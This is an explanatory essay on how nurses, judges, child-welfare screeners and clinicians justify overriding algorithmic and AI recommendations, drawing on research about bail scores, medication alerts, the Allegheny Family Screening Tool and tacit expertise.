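# How human experts justify departing from algorithmic or AI recommendations

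## What it means to depart from a recommendation

Doctors, nurses, judges, social workers, forecasters and lenders make many of their decisions with advice from an automated system. The system may be a machine-learning model, a statistical score like those American courts have used since the 1970s, or a simple rule triggered when a reading crosses a threshold. A person usually makes the final decision. A departure, or override, is a decision that differs from what the system recommended. Its justification is the set of reasons people give to show that it was right, or at least reasonable.

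Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, had to justify departing from a recommendation on the spot. An elderly woman had arrived in his emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol called for giving her intravenous fluids quickly. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he warned that so much fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician overheard the argument and, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports instead that the patient received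 fluids slowly. The hospital would not discuss the case. It is also unclear how sophisticated the software was, and the AI Incident Database's entry for *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes the alert only as "purportedly" AI-generated.

### Predictions and recommendations

The flag on Hart's screen was a prediction that the patient had or would develop sepsis. The hospital's protocol attached a recommended action to that flag, which was to give fluids. Hart reportedly objected to the fluids, and the patient may well have had sepsis.

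A recommendation differs from the prediction it is based on, though people tend to call both an "algorithm". Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes a recommendation as a normative mapping from predictions to actions, because somebody has to decide how much risk is too much and data cannot settle that. Her example is bail in Kentucky. From March 2011, court officers there scored each arrested person on a twelve-question checklist. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and the lack of a settled local address added two. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges heard only the level. In June 2011, a new state law left the scoring unchanged but recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money.

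The new recommendation to release defendants without money bail covered about 90 per cent of cases. Judges had previously granted such release in 32 per cent. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing, and a cutoff of 2 would have pushed them towards more money bail. All of these recommendations are compatible with the same predictions.

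Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among cases near the cut-off, even though judges had already been using the risk levels in most cases. The tool was a points checklist fitted by regression, so this finding is about an older statistical score, not current AI. Her explanation is that judges who follow a lenient recommendation can deflect blame to the legislature if someone they release commits a crime, whereas judges who depart from a recommendation cannot. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not show judges' actual reasons. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build the same idea into a theoretical model in which the recommendation acts as a default and departing from it carries a penalty, so a doctor or judge may follow it too closely.

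### Kinds of departure

Albright's model of the bail judge is simple enough to write out, and it helps in sorting departures. The judge sets money bail when

*p* × *M* > *q* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the defendant, if released without money bail, will miss court or be rearrested, and *M* is the harm that would result. Similarly, *q* is the chance that money bail will leave the defendant in jail, and *D* is the harm of jailing someone. Albright counts only harm to the judge's reputation, but the inequality also applies to a conscientious judge weighing harm to the public and the defendant.

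One way to depart from a recommendation is to reach a different *p* because of private information, meaning facts about the case that the practitioner has and the system lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, give the examples of a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo. The health-policy researcher Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American that in hospitals the missing facts include how patients walk and how they answer questions. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) found that emergency dispatchers keep the whereabouts of field teams, and a sense of when each team will be free, only in their heads.

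Some private information is easy to state, such as "she is on dialysis". Some is tacit knowledge, which guides skilled judgement although its holder cannot fully state it. Some of what feels like private information is worthless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi contrast the judge's extra facts with what they call noise, which includes the effects of fatigue and vivid cues, such as demeanour, that are poor guides to the outcome. A judge has no obvious way to tell by introspection whether a decision reflects extra facts or noise.

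A person can also accept the system's estimate and still reject the action it recommends. Suppose money bail has an even chance of leaving a defendant in jail, and a judge thinks misconduct is twice as bad as a needless detention. That judge should set money bail once the risk of misconduct passes 25 per cent. A colleague who thinks misconduct is five times as bad should do so from 10 per cent. They will decide differently about a defendant whose risk is 15 per cent, even if they agree on all the facts, because their thresholds differ. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 20, 35 or 45 per cent chance of reoffending should count as high risk, and treat this as a normative question.

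Values can diverge more deeply when the practitioner cares about something the system does not measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case that Obermeyer and colleagues published in 2019. American health systems were choosing patients for extra care with a commercial algorithm that predicted each patient's future cost and treated cost as need. Its cost predictions were accurate, but the health system had historically spent less on Black patients, who at the same score had 26.3 per cent more active chronic conditions than white patients. Retraining the algorithm to predict illness would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A doctor who enrolled a sick patient with a low score would have been disagreeing with the use of cost as a measure of need, not with the cost prediction. Decision-makers are not always free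 to act on their own values, though. The legal purpose of bail is to secure appearance in court and public safety, so a judge who sets it high as a punishment has departed from the recommendation on a ground the law does not allow.

Experts may also depart from a recommendation because they distrust the system, a reason that concerns its record more than the patient or defendant in front of them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, estimated for Scientific American that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false alarms. Each false alarm takes a nurse away from another patient, so the grievance is real, but it is a weak reason for ignoring the next alert. If the condition can kill, an alert that is right half the time is worth answering every time. Distrust also varies between workplaces. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research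 on judges and risk tools, reports that judges differ widely in how closely they follow the tools and that their organisations influence how far they resist.

A more recent source of departures is advice from a second AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models a decision-maker who combines the official system's advice with that of a personal AI. The departure may then reflect none of the person's own private information, and the person may never have seen the reasons behind it.

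### The broken leg

The standard example of a justified departure comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared the predictions of clinicians with those of statistical formulas. A sociologist has an equation that predicts who goes to the cinema, and it gives Professor X a probability of 0.84 of going on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his leg a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast. It would be foolish to stick with 0.84, because the broken leg outweighs everything in the equation and is too rare for anyone to have included. Rare facts like this may be common in aggregate, since there are so many different ones.

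Meehl did not think this example gave professionals much licence to depart from recommendations. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl (1996) argued in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the example is so persuasive because anyone can verify a hip cast with almost no chance of error, and everyone knows how it affects a person's mobility. But a parole board that sets aside a score because a prisoner seems to have matured may be wrong about both the prisoner's maturity and its effect on reoffending.

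Grove and Meehl also make an arithmetical argument. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make the same 100 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 80. They score the same on those 80, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20. If the clinician is right on 12 of those and the formula on 8, the clinician finishes four ahead overall. Clinicians who spotted real broken legs (facts outside the formula that should change its prediction) more often than false ones would therefore beat the formula overall, but clinicians seldom beat it. Of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl counted, nearly all of them comparisons with older statistical methods, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the clinician. They conclude that broken-leg departures "tend to be incorrect", and they attribute this to people remembering the times they corrected the formula and forgetting the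 times they introduced a mistake.

The conclusion is a little too strong. By the same arithmetic, the 64 studies in which clinicians and formulas did about equally well imply that clinicians were right in about half the disagreements. These were also not all overrides in the sense used here, because the comparison counts any case where clinician and formula differed, whether or not the clinician had seen the formula's answer. Grove and Meehl concede that many disagreements, perhaps most, involve no special fact, and that the clinician has weighed the same facts as the formula, but less well and less consistently from one case to the next. Good broken-leg departures could be a minority of the disagreements, and banning them would then make matters worse. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They advised departing occasionally, on clear-cut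 facts, and setting a high threshold for doing so. Finding out how often departures help requires experiments and court and hospital records.

Hart's catheter largely meets this standard. Anyone at the bedside could see it, and the danger of fluid to a patient with failing kidneys was generally accepted. It is weaker than the hip cast on the second count, because too much fluid might have reached her lungs, whereas a hip cast rules out a trip to the cinema.

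### Cause, justification and correctness

People ask what caused a departure, what reasons support it, and whether it was right. They often mistake the answer to one of these questions for the answer to another.

In Kentucky a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the court officer on the phone, such as "flight risk". Those words are at least the start of a justification, and they may also be the cause of the decision. If the judge constructed the reason afterwards and it did not produce the decision, it is a rationalisation. If Albright is right about blame, a judge may have set money bail for fear of the headlines, and no judge would give that as the reason. If the cause was the inconsistent weighting that Grove and Meehl describe, even a candid judge could not report it, because the judge would not know that a similar defendant had been released the week before.

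A rationalisation can still be a good justification. If the defendant was about to leave the state, money bail was defensible whatever the judge's actual reason for setting it. Conversely, a nurse may truthfully report that she acted because a patient's skin looked wrong, but a colleague who did not see the skin has little basis for judging her decision.

Whether it was correct to follow or override a recommendation is a separate question, and harder to answer than it looks. In 2023 Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento, described a sepsis alert that she felt sure was mistaken because the algorithm did not account for her patient's leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, she believed that she needed a physician's approval to override it, so she drew the blood, and the test came back negative. She was right about the sepsis, but drawing blood was not necessarily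 a mistake, since a test for a lethal infection can be worth doing even when the infection is unlikely. The decision should be judged by what she and the hospital could have known beforehand.

Often no outcome shows whether a departure was right. In *Who decides?*, an account of Albright's research, McKay (2025) notes that mistakes show up only after the lenient choice. Everyone will know if a released defendant fails to appear in court. Jailing the defendant removes that possibility, so a judge who departs from a recommendation to release will almost never see proof of having been wrong.

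### Who a justification is for

A justification for departing from a recommendation is first of all for the practitioner, who needs to know whether the hunch comes from a relevant fact the algorithm missed or from a bad night's sleep. An embarrassing reason is as useful for this as a respectable one. A colleague wants a reason they can check and act on. Hart's physician, for example, could look at the catheter and change the order within minutes.

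Supervisors have to maintain a protocol, and they want to know why a case is an exception and who will answer for it. Nurses and hospitals disagree about how much freedom supervisors allow. Beebe said she could face discipline if she overrode an alert and was wrong. Her hospital replied that the protocol was recommended, not required, and that it disciplined nobody for an override unless it blatantly violated standards of care. In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, a union with a stake in the argument, 24 per cent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of those, 17 per cent said they were allowed to override the system, 31 per cent said they were not, and 34 per cent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor.

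A patient or client wants a reason that is about them. McKay describes a Kentucky defendant, Keith White, who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. "Flight risk" may satisfy a court officer, but a man in that position would want to know what in his own history suggested he might flee. He would also be entitled to ask about the odds. Grove and Meehl imagine a patient who asks how often an operation works, and the physician recommending it replies that statistics are beside the point because every patient is unique. They think nobody should be content with that answer.

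A court usually reviews the decision after harm has occurred. In a negligence case, it asks whether the practitioner met the standard of care, the conduct expected of a reasonably careful practitioner in the same circumstances, and looks for evidence of what the practitioner knew and thought at the time. *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, a Bizcommunity article written from the malpractice insurer's perspective, therefore advises doctors to record why they agreed or disagreed with the software and what they did next. It also warns that following the software does not by itself meet the standard, so doctors may have to justify accepting a recommendation too.

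## The reasons practitioners give

### Medication alerts

The largest records of override reasons come from prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and warns of problems such as a drug interaction or a dose that looks too high. The doctor can usually cancel the order, change it or carry on, and those who carry on are often shown a menu of reasons to choose from. These systems apply fixed rules, so this evidence concerns older alerts, not current AI. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode 46 to 96 per cent of alerts.

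Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined two and a half years of alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors had overridden 4.2 million of 4.4 million, or 95 per cent. For 37.7 per cent of the overrides they selected no reason, and for 43.4 per cent they chose "physician approved override", which records only that a physician made the decision. Most of the other menu options also named who had looked at the order without giving a reason for letting it through. Doctors typed their own entry about three times in a thousand, and 68 per cent of those entries were meaningless characters, such as "S" or "Gjgfh". A few of the rest were informative, including one in which a doctor explained that a patient was struggling because repeat prescriptions fell due on different dates.

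This looks like carelessness, but most of the decisions were sound. Two assessors compared 307 of the overrides with the patients' records and judged 244 of them appropriate. About 80 per cent of all the alerts warned of a duplicate drug, and a doctor could set off several of these just by making up a 9-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths. There is not much to explain in a case like that. Allergy warnings were another matter: the assessors approved only 16 of 37 overrides of alerts about a new drug allergy. (They sampled similar numbers of most alert types, however common each was, so their overall figure of 79 per cent does not describe all four million overrides.)

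Whether an expert fills in the reason field is poor evidence of whether the decision was good. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied 36 primary-care practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals. A committee there had cut back the alert rules to reduce false alarms, and clinicians had to choose a reason before overriding a serious drug-interaction alert. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, 496 in all. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 44 per cent, followed by a promise to adjust the dose and a statement that the patient had already tolerated the combination.

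A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate, based on the pair of drugs rather than the stated reason. For instance, the panel counted any override of the warning about sildenafil with nitroglycerin as inappropriate, because the combination can make blood pressure fall sharply. The researchers then checked the charts for the remaining 338 overrides to see whether clinicians had done what they said they would. In 121 of these, the clinician had said they would monitor the patient, but the charts showed monitoring in only 43. In 80 cases, clinicians had chosen "other" from the menu of reasons and typed nothing, and the reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them. The sample consisted of the clinicians who overrode most often, so these rates may not be typical.

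"Will monitor" is a promise, so it is a good justification only if someone keeps it. When a clinician did not order the test, the charts do not show whether they never meant to order it or meant to and forgot.

Reviewers tested the reasons more directly in a study of kidney alerts at the same group of practices. These alerts warn that a patient's kidneys may be too weak for a drug or its usual dose. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, checked the charts for evidence supporting each stated reason and judged 85 of 289 overrides (29 per cent) appropriate. The most common reason was "patient has tolerated this drug in the past". Doctors and nurse practitioners gave it 180 times, and reviewers judged 58 of those overrides appropriate. Past tolerance is reassuring only if the kidneys still work as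 well as before, so the reviewers looked for stable kidney function over the previous six months.

Another option on that menu was "new evidence supports therapy of this type". Clinicians chose it 20 times, and the reviewers approved 8 of those decisions, but for reasons other than new evidence. Either the patient's kidney function was close to the alert threshold, or the clinician had tried a substitute first or started with the smallest dose.

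Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the most common reasons were that the clinician would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. These may not be doctors' main reasons, because the answers depend partly on which reasons the menus list. The Boston menu for drug interactions had four specific reasons and "other". None of the four was that the patient wanted the drug or that the doctor thought the alert was unreliable, so a doctor with either reason had to type it or select a reason that was untrue.

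### Typed justifications

Free text avoids this problem, provided people write something. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* analysed 560 reasons typed by 50 primary-care clinicians at a Chicago health system in 2019. The alerts, again rule-based, appeared when a clinician ordered opioids, risky drugs for an older patient on several medicines, or tests that guidelines discourage in older people. They asked for a written reason that colleagues could see, an approach called accountable justification, which earlier trials had found to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing. If the clinician wrote nothing, the chart would state that no justification was given. Clinicians typed a reason in 64 per cent of encounters, and the average entry was 29 characters long.

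Many entries named a diagnosis or symptom, such as "anxiety" or "acute pain". Others described the circumstances: the prescription was for a few days only, the patient had taken the drug for years without trouble, or other treatments had failed. The remaining theme was conversation with the patient. One clinician wrote that they discussed the risks at every visit, aiming to stop the drug, but that the patient was very reluctant. Others wrote only "discussed", so a colleague could not learn from the entry what the patient wanted.

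These entries differ in whether they address the reason for the alert. "Anxiety" explains why a doctor would want to prescribe something, but the alert was about the prescription's danger to an older patient, and being anxious does not make it safer. "Has tried 4 other therapies" is a better answer, since the opioid alert listed alternative treatments. "Pt has urinary frequency" shows that the urine-test alert did not apply, because it was meant for women with only vague symptoms. It would not have appeared if the doctor had already recorded this specific symptom.

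Three physicians rated how clinically appropriate the justifications were on a nine-point scale. They put 65 per cent in the uncertain middle band and had to discuss 70 per cent before settling on a rating. They saw only the typed text, not the rest of the chart, so their ratings show how little a colleague could conclude from the note alone rather than how good the prescribing was.

### What child-welfare screeners say

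Interviews can bring out reasons that practitioners would not choose from a menu or type into a chart. Some of the most detailed reasons concern the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a machine-learning score that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. The tool appears to still be in use, since the county's undated official page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense.

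When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a call screener questions the caller, searches county records and recommends whether to investigate. The screener also runs the tool, and a supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires the county to investigate reports alleging abuse, so the tool matters for others, such as reports of truancy. It produces a score from 1 to 20. In the original version, one model estimated how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and another estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care in that time if it did. Staff saw the higher of the two scores.

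The score is a prediction, but a foster-care score of 18 or more also triggered a message that investigation was mandatory. In practice this was a strong recommendation, because supervisors could override it if they documented their reasons. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that supervisors overrode it for 21 per cent of the children to whom it applied.

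Their interviews and those in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) apparently come from the same visits to the same 13 workers (nine screeners and four supervisors), so the two papers should count as one small body of evidence. This evidence has an advantage over most interview studies because the workers gave some of their reasons before anyone knew how the case would turn out. The researchers sat beside 11 of them and asked them to think aloud as they made decisions.

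Workers said they relied mainly on the details of the allegation and on what callers told them. In one case the score seemed high because the file included the child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but the workers chose to investigate because a worrying relative was visiting, which the tool could not take into account. Cheng and colleagues observed a screener who saw no point in investigating a family with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody. These are all broken legs in Meehl's sense, or close to it, because a supervisor could verify each fact and see why it mattered. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that this kind of cross-checking explains how workers in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) overrode many scores that a software fault had made wrong.

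Other reasons concerned facts that the tool did have. Repeated reports about a family raise its score, but workers often discounted them when they believed that separated parents were reporting each other out of spite. One screener also set aside a parent's criminal history because the last ten years were clean and the parent seemed to have started a new life. Workers who discount repeated reports are relying partly on information the tool lacks, because they have spoken to the callers. The judgement about the criminal record is closer to that of the parole board Grove and Meehl warned about, since an old conviction may still have predictive value and it is harder to verify that a parent has changed than that they served a jail sentence.

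The workers and the tool also assessed different things. The workers wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool estimated what would happen over two years. One supervisor gave the example of a teenager who is reported for missing school and gets a high score because of the family's long history with public services. The supervisor did not think truancy put a 15- or 16-year-old at high risk. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted its target outcomes better than the workers did, but this does not settle the disagreement, because the workers were not trying to predict those outcomes. But it is unclear whether the workers were entitled to choose their own aim, since Kawakami and colleagues report that the department's administrators had long objected to the workers' focus on immediate safety.

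Workload was another reason. One supervisor decided not to investigate a case with a score of 13, reasoning that caseworkers already had too much to do. One screener guessed that the county would need at least 50 per cent more caseworkers if it always followed the tool. This reason concerns the agency, and it would be hard to give to the family involved.

Some workers also distrusted the tool. One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 when running the tool again, with no apparent change in the information. Five of the screeners thought that people over-report Black families and that this bias enters the score through county records, so they tried to allow for it. Most of the workers knew very little about how the tool worked, because the county had deliberately withheld details to keep staff from manipulating the inputs. They made up for this by betting on what a score would be and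 by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

What workers learned about the score was only partly right. They correctly thought that repeated reports raise it, but they also believed that listing more people on a report raises it, when a larger number of children actually lowers it. One screener told the researchers that the allegation made no difference, then added new allegations to a case and watched the score go up. A worker who dismisses a score because "it's only high because there are so many children" may be sincerely giving the real reason for the departure, even though that reason is factually wrong.

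Workers sometimes followed a recommendation even when they had a reason to depart from it. They knew that an analytics team reviewed how often they overrode the mandatory label, and some said they had agreed with a high score against their own judgement. One did not want to be "accused of not using the tool". Overriding the label also meant writing an explanation, which they found tedious. Records of override reasons therefore leave out people who had the same doubts but followed the recommendation.

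### One recommendation, three clinicians

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that newer workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. But inexperience can also be a reason to depart from a recommendation, as Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) illustrate with an invented example in *Learning from Disagreement*.

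A 67-year-old patient has heart failure, and an AI system recommends that the primary-care clinician start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of being hospitalised for heart failure by about 26 per cent. Three clinicians receive this recommendation:

- Clinician A, an experienced internist, checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, finds both in range and accepts.
- Clinician B, a nurse practitioner two years out of training, agrees with the guideline but has never started the drug unaided, and refers the patient to a cardiologist instead.
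- Clinician C, also early in her career, accepts because she accepts 95 per cent of recommendations.

Only B departs from the recommendation, and B has no objection to it. A count would show two responses for the drug and one against, although only A has considered the question. Singh and colleagues add that a clinician could make the same referral for financial reasons. Where insurers pay for each visit, a referral brings in more visits and moves the perceived liability elsewhere. A clinician might be reluctant to give either inexperience or income as the reason for an override.

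Their concern is with AI systems that learn from overrides. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians refer such patients because they are unsure how to start the drug. A system that takes each override as a vote will learn to stop recommending it, although the recommendation was right and the clinicians needed help. The paper's remedy is to give more weight to overrides by skilled clinicians. It models the chance that a clinician prefers an alternative to the recommendation as

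*P* = σ(β × [*value of the alternative* − *value of the recommendation*]), with β = β₀ + β₁κ

Here κ is the clinician's skill at this kind of treatment, from 0 to 1, and β₀ and β₁ are positive constants. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives one half when the two values are equal. A more skilled clinician has a larger β and picks the better option more reliably, so the system learns more from that clinician's choices.

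The formula does not quite fit the example. If the recommendation is better, the bracketed term is negative and the probability of an override is below one half, however unskilled the clinician, so 35 overrides out of 50 could occur only by chance. The model treats lack of skill as noise that makes choices more random, but B's caution biases B's choices in the same direction every time. The model also assumes that the drug has the same value whoever starts it. If B would manage the treatment badly, referral may be the right decision for B's patient, and "I have not done this before" is then a good justification as well as a gap in training.

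Skill is also hard to measure. Clinicians do not label their overrides, so the system has to infer who is skilled, partly from how well its current estimate of the right treatment predicts each clinician's choices. An expert who disagrees with the system for good reasons could therefore look incompetent. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the results against patient outcomes, but they have not tested the proposal. They work for a company called Altitude and say that validation is under way and that they will report it separately.

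Clinicians now also get advice by asking language models. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 clinicians as they worked through written cases with such tools. Left to themselves, the clinicians mostly used the model to look things up, skimmed its answer for one detail that confirmed what they thought, and moved on. The study examined how they used the model rather than their reasons for rejecting its advice. But a clinician can skim past a suggestion in a chat window without clicking on anything, so this kind of departure may leave no recorded override reason.

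Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types: private information, clinical disagreement, practical obstacles, local protocols and lack of skill. They have no separate type for a patient's refusal or for distrust of the system, which the Allegheny workers often expressed. The types in the following table cover both. One departure can involve several types, and an entry like "physician approved override" fits none of them.

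| Type of reason | Example | Source of the example | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | The father in the file is in jail and has no contact with the child | Kawakami and colleagues | Whether the fact is true, and whether the system already had it |
| Patient preference | The patient is very reluctant to stop a risky drug | *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* | What the patient was told and chose |
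| Feasibility | Caseworkers have no room for another investigation | Kawakami and colleagues | Workload at the time, and whether other cases got the same treatment |
| Values | The child's safety now matters more than risk over two years | Cheng and colleagues | Whether the law and the agency leave that choice to the worker |
| Distrust | The score changed from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason | Kawakami and colleagues | The system's error record, and whether the worker is right about how it works |
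| Own limits of skill | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug unaided (invented case) | Singh and colleagues | The clinician's experience, and how long the referral delayed treatment |

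## Why some reasons cannot be put into words

Practitioners leave many reasons out of the record because nobody asked for them or because typing them would take too long. They leave out others because they cannot state them. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described this inability when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Nisbett and Wilson (1977) explain in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that he meant people can do skilled work without being able to describe what they are doing, and can make fine distinctions without knowing how to say what they base them on.

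The emergency dispatchers who remember where field teams are could tell a colleague but have not written it down, so their knowledge is not tacit in this sense. Asking people does not settle whether their knowledge is tacit or merely unspoken, because someone who cannot answer "why?" may be able to answer a better question.

Medical notes omit both unspoken and tacit knowledge. Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, surveyed 39 physicians and interviewed four. One interviewee, a hospital resident, described notes as compressed documents, shaped by time pressure and billing, in which doctors record a conclusion and keep much of the reasoning to themselves. That reasoning is mostly unspoken rather than tacit. A senior lung and critical-care physician described something closer to Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. This doctor often became concerned about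 a patient before being able to explain why, from some combination of the patient's appearance, breathing effort and change over time, and found these judgements hard to document.

The survey is weaker evidence of how common this is. On five-point scales, the physicians rated their reliance on intuition at 3.62 and their reliance on explicit reasoning at 3.95. Yi and colleagues average the intuition rating with one for difficulty in verbalising to get a "tacit reasoning index" of 3.54. The index is an average of opinions, so it does not mean that 70 per cent of medical reasoning is tacit. Asking people about their tacit reasoning is also an awkward way to measure it, since they may not know what they are leaving out. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may unintentionally rationalise when they describe past cases.

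### From cue to action

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, explain what happens when an expert just sees what to do. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein much of his studying experts whose intuition served them well. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept a definition by Herbert Simon, who studied chess masters: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A nurse recognises that a baby is gravely ill much as a small child recognises a dog. The nurse cannot list the signs behind that judgement, just as the child cannot list the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

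Klein's research began with fire crew commanders, who have no time to list their options. Commanders usually thought of only one option, which was usually enough, though Klein and his colleagues had guessed that they would compare two.

The process starts with a cue, such as a sign that a house may be about to collapse. The cue matches a pattern that the commander has learned over more than a decade of real and imagined fires. (By one estimate, a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.) From the pattern, the commander forms an idea of what will happen next, such as how the flames will spread, and thinks of an action. The commander then imagines carrying it out and, if it seems to work, gives the order. If the action has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, or turns to the next most plausible option if there is no easy adjustment.

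A fire commander can describe what they did and usually what they expected to happen, but they match cues to patterns automatically and may never be aware of the cue behind the expectation. A commander who has to justify pulling a crew out may therefore say only that the house is going to collapse, which gives a colleague the prediction but no evidence for it.

Some cues are especially hard to point to because they are things that did not happen. The senior physician in Yi and colleagues' study often picked out a finding because it did not fit the expected course of the illness, even if it was not the largest abnormality. A resident reasoned from missing signs, such as a patient's failure to improve after treatment. An alert that triggers only when a reading crosses a threshold will miss a reading that looks acceptable but should have improved by now. A doctor who reacts to that reading will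 disagree with the software and have little evidence on the screen to support the decision.

### Regularity and feedback

Kahneman and Klein agree that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn to recognise them, which takes practice and good feedback. Poker is regular enough for players to develop skill, even though chance makes them lose some hands they played well. By contrast, any public information that could predict share prices should already be reflected in them, so a trader's hunch about a stock deserves less trust than a fire commander's hunch about a building.

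The conditions apply to tasks more than to professions. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they were expert at some of their tasks and not at others, a mix that Kahneman and Klein think is normal.

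Bail judges get plenty of practice, but only their lenient mistakes come to light, so even after thirty years they may learn little about the defendants they jailed needlessly. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to identify hospital patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. He had practice and what looked like prompt feedback, but he was causing the illnesses that seemed to confirm his hunches.

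An expert cannot tell by introspection whether a hunch comes from skill. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information seems, so a few weak and repetitive clues can produce a strong conviction. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt that he knew each one and could predict their performance. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he continued to feel just as sure about each new candidate.

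### A nurse's worry

Nurses sometimes report being worried about a patient whose measurements do not yet explain why. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter of nurses in a neonatal intensive-care unit. These nurses could detect babies who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not say how they did it.

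The researchers then used cognitive task analysis, a kind of interview in which experts go back through specific incidents and the interviewer probes for what they noticed. The interviews showed that the nurses were using a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers turned into a training programme for new nurses.

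The nurses could therefore put much of what they knew into words once someone asked in the right way. Some of the cues were not in the textbooks, so a textbook would not have helped a colleague who demanded a reason. A colleague who knew the signs of infection in adults might have been wrongly reassured by a nurse's correct observation.

Kahneman and Klein's account gives no figure for how often such worry is right. To judge that, one would need to know how many healthy babies worried the nurses too. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 babies develop a serious infection, and that nurses worry about 60 babies, including 15 of the 20. The predictive value of worry is then

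15 / 60 = 25 per cent

When the nurses worried about a baby, they would be wrong three times out of four, and they would miss five infections. But their worry would still raise the estimated chance that the baby was infected from 2 per cent to 25 per cent, which is a good reason to draw blood even if the monitoring software has raised no alarm. Even an impressive list of infections that nurses caught early is not enough to calculate the 25 per cent figure.

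### Sincere reasons that were not the cause

People can also state a reason fluently and be wrong about it. Nisbett and Wilson point out that people usually cannot say how they just remembered a name, but will readily explain why they took a job or like a friend. The researchers suspected that these explanations were not memories of the decision.

In one study, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

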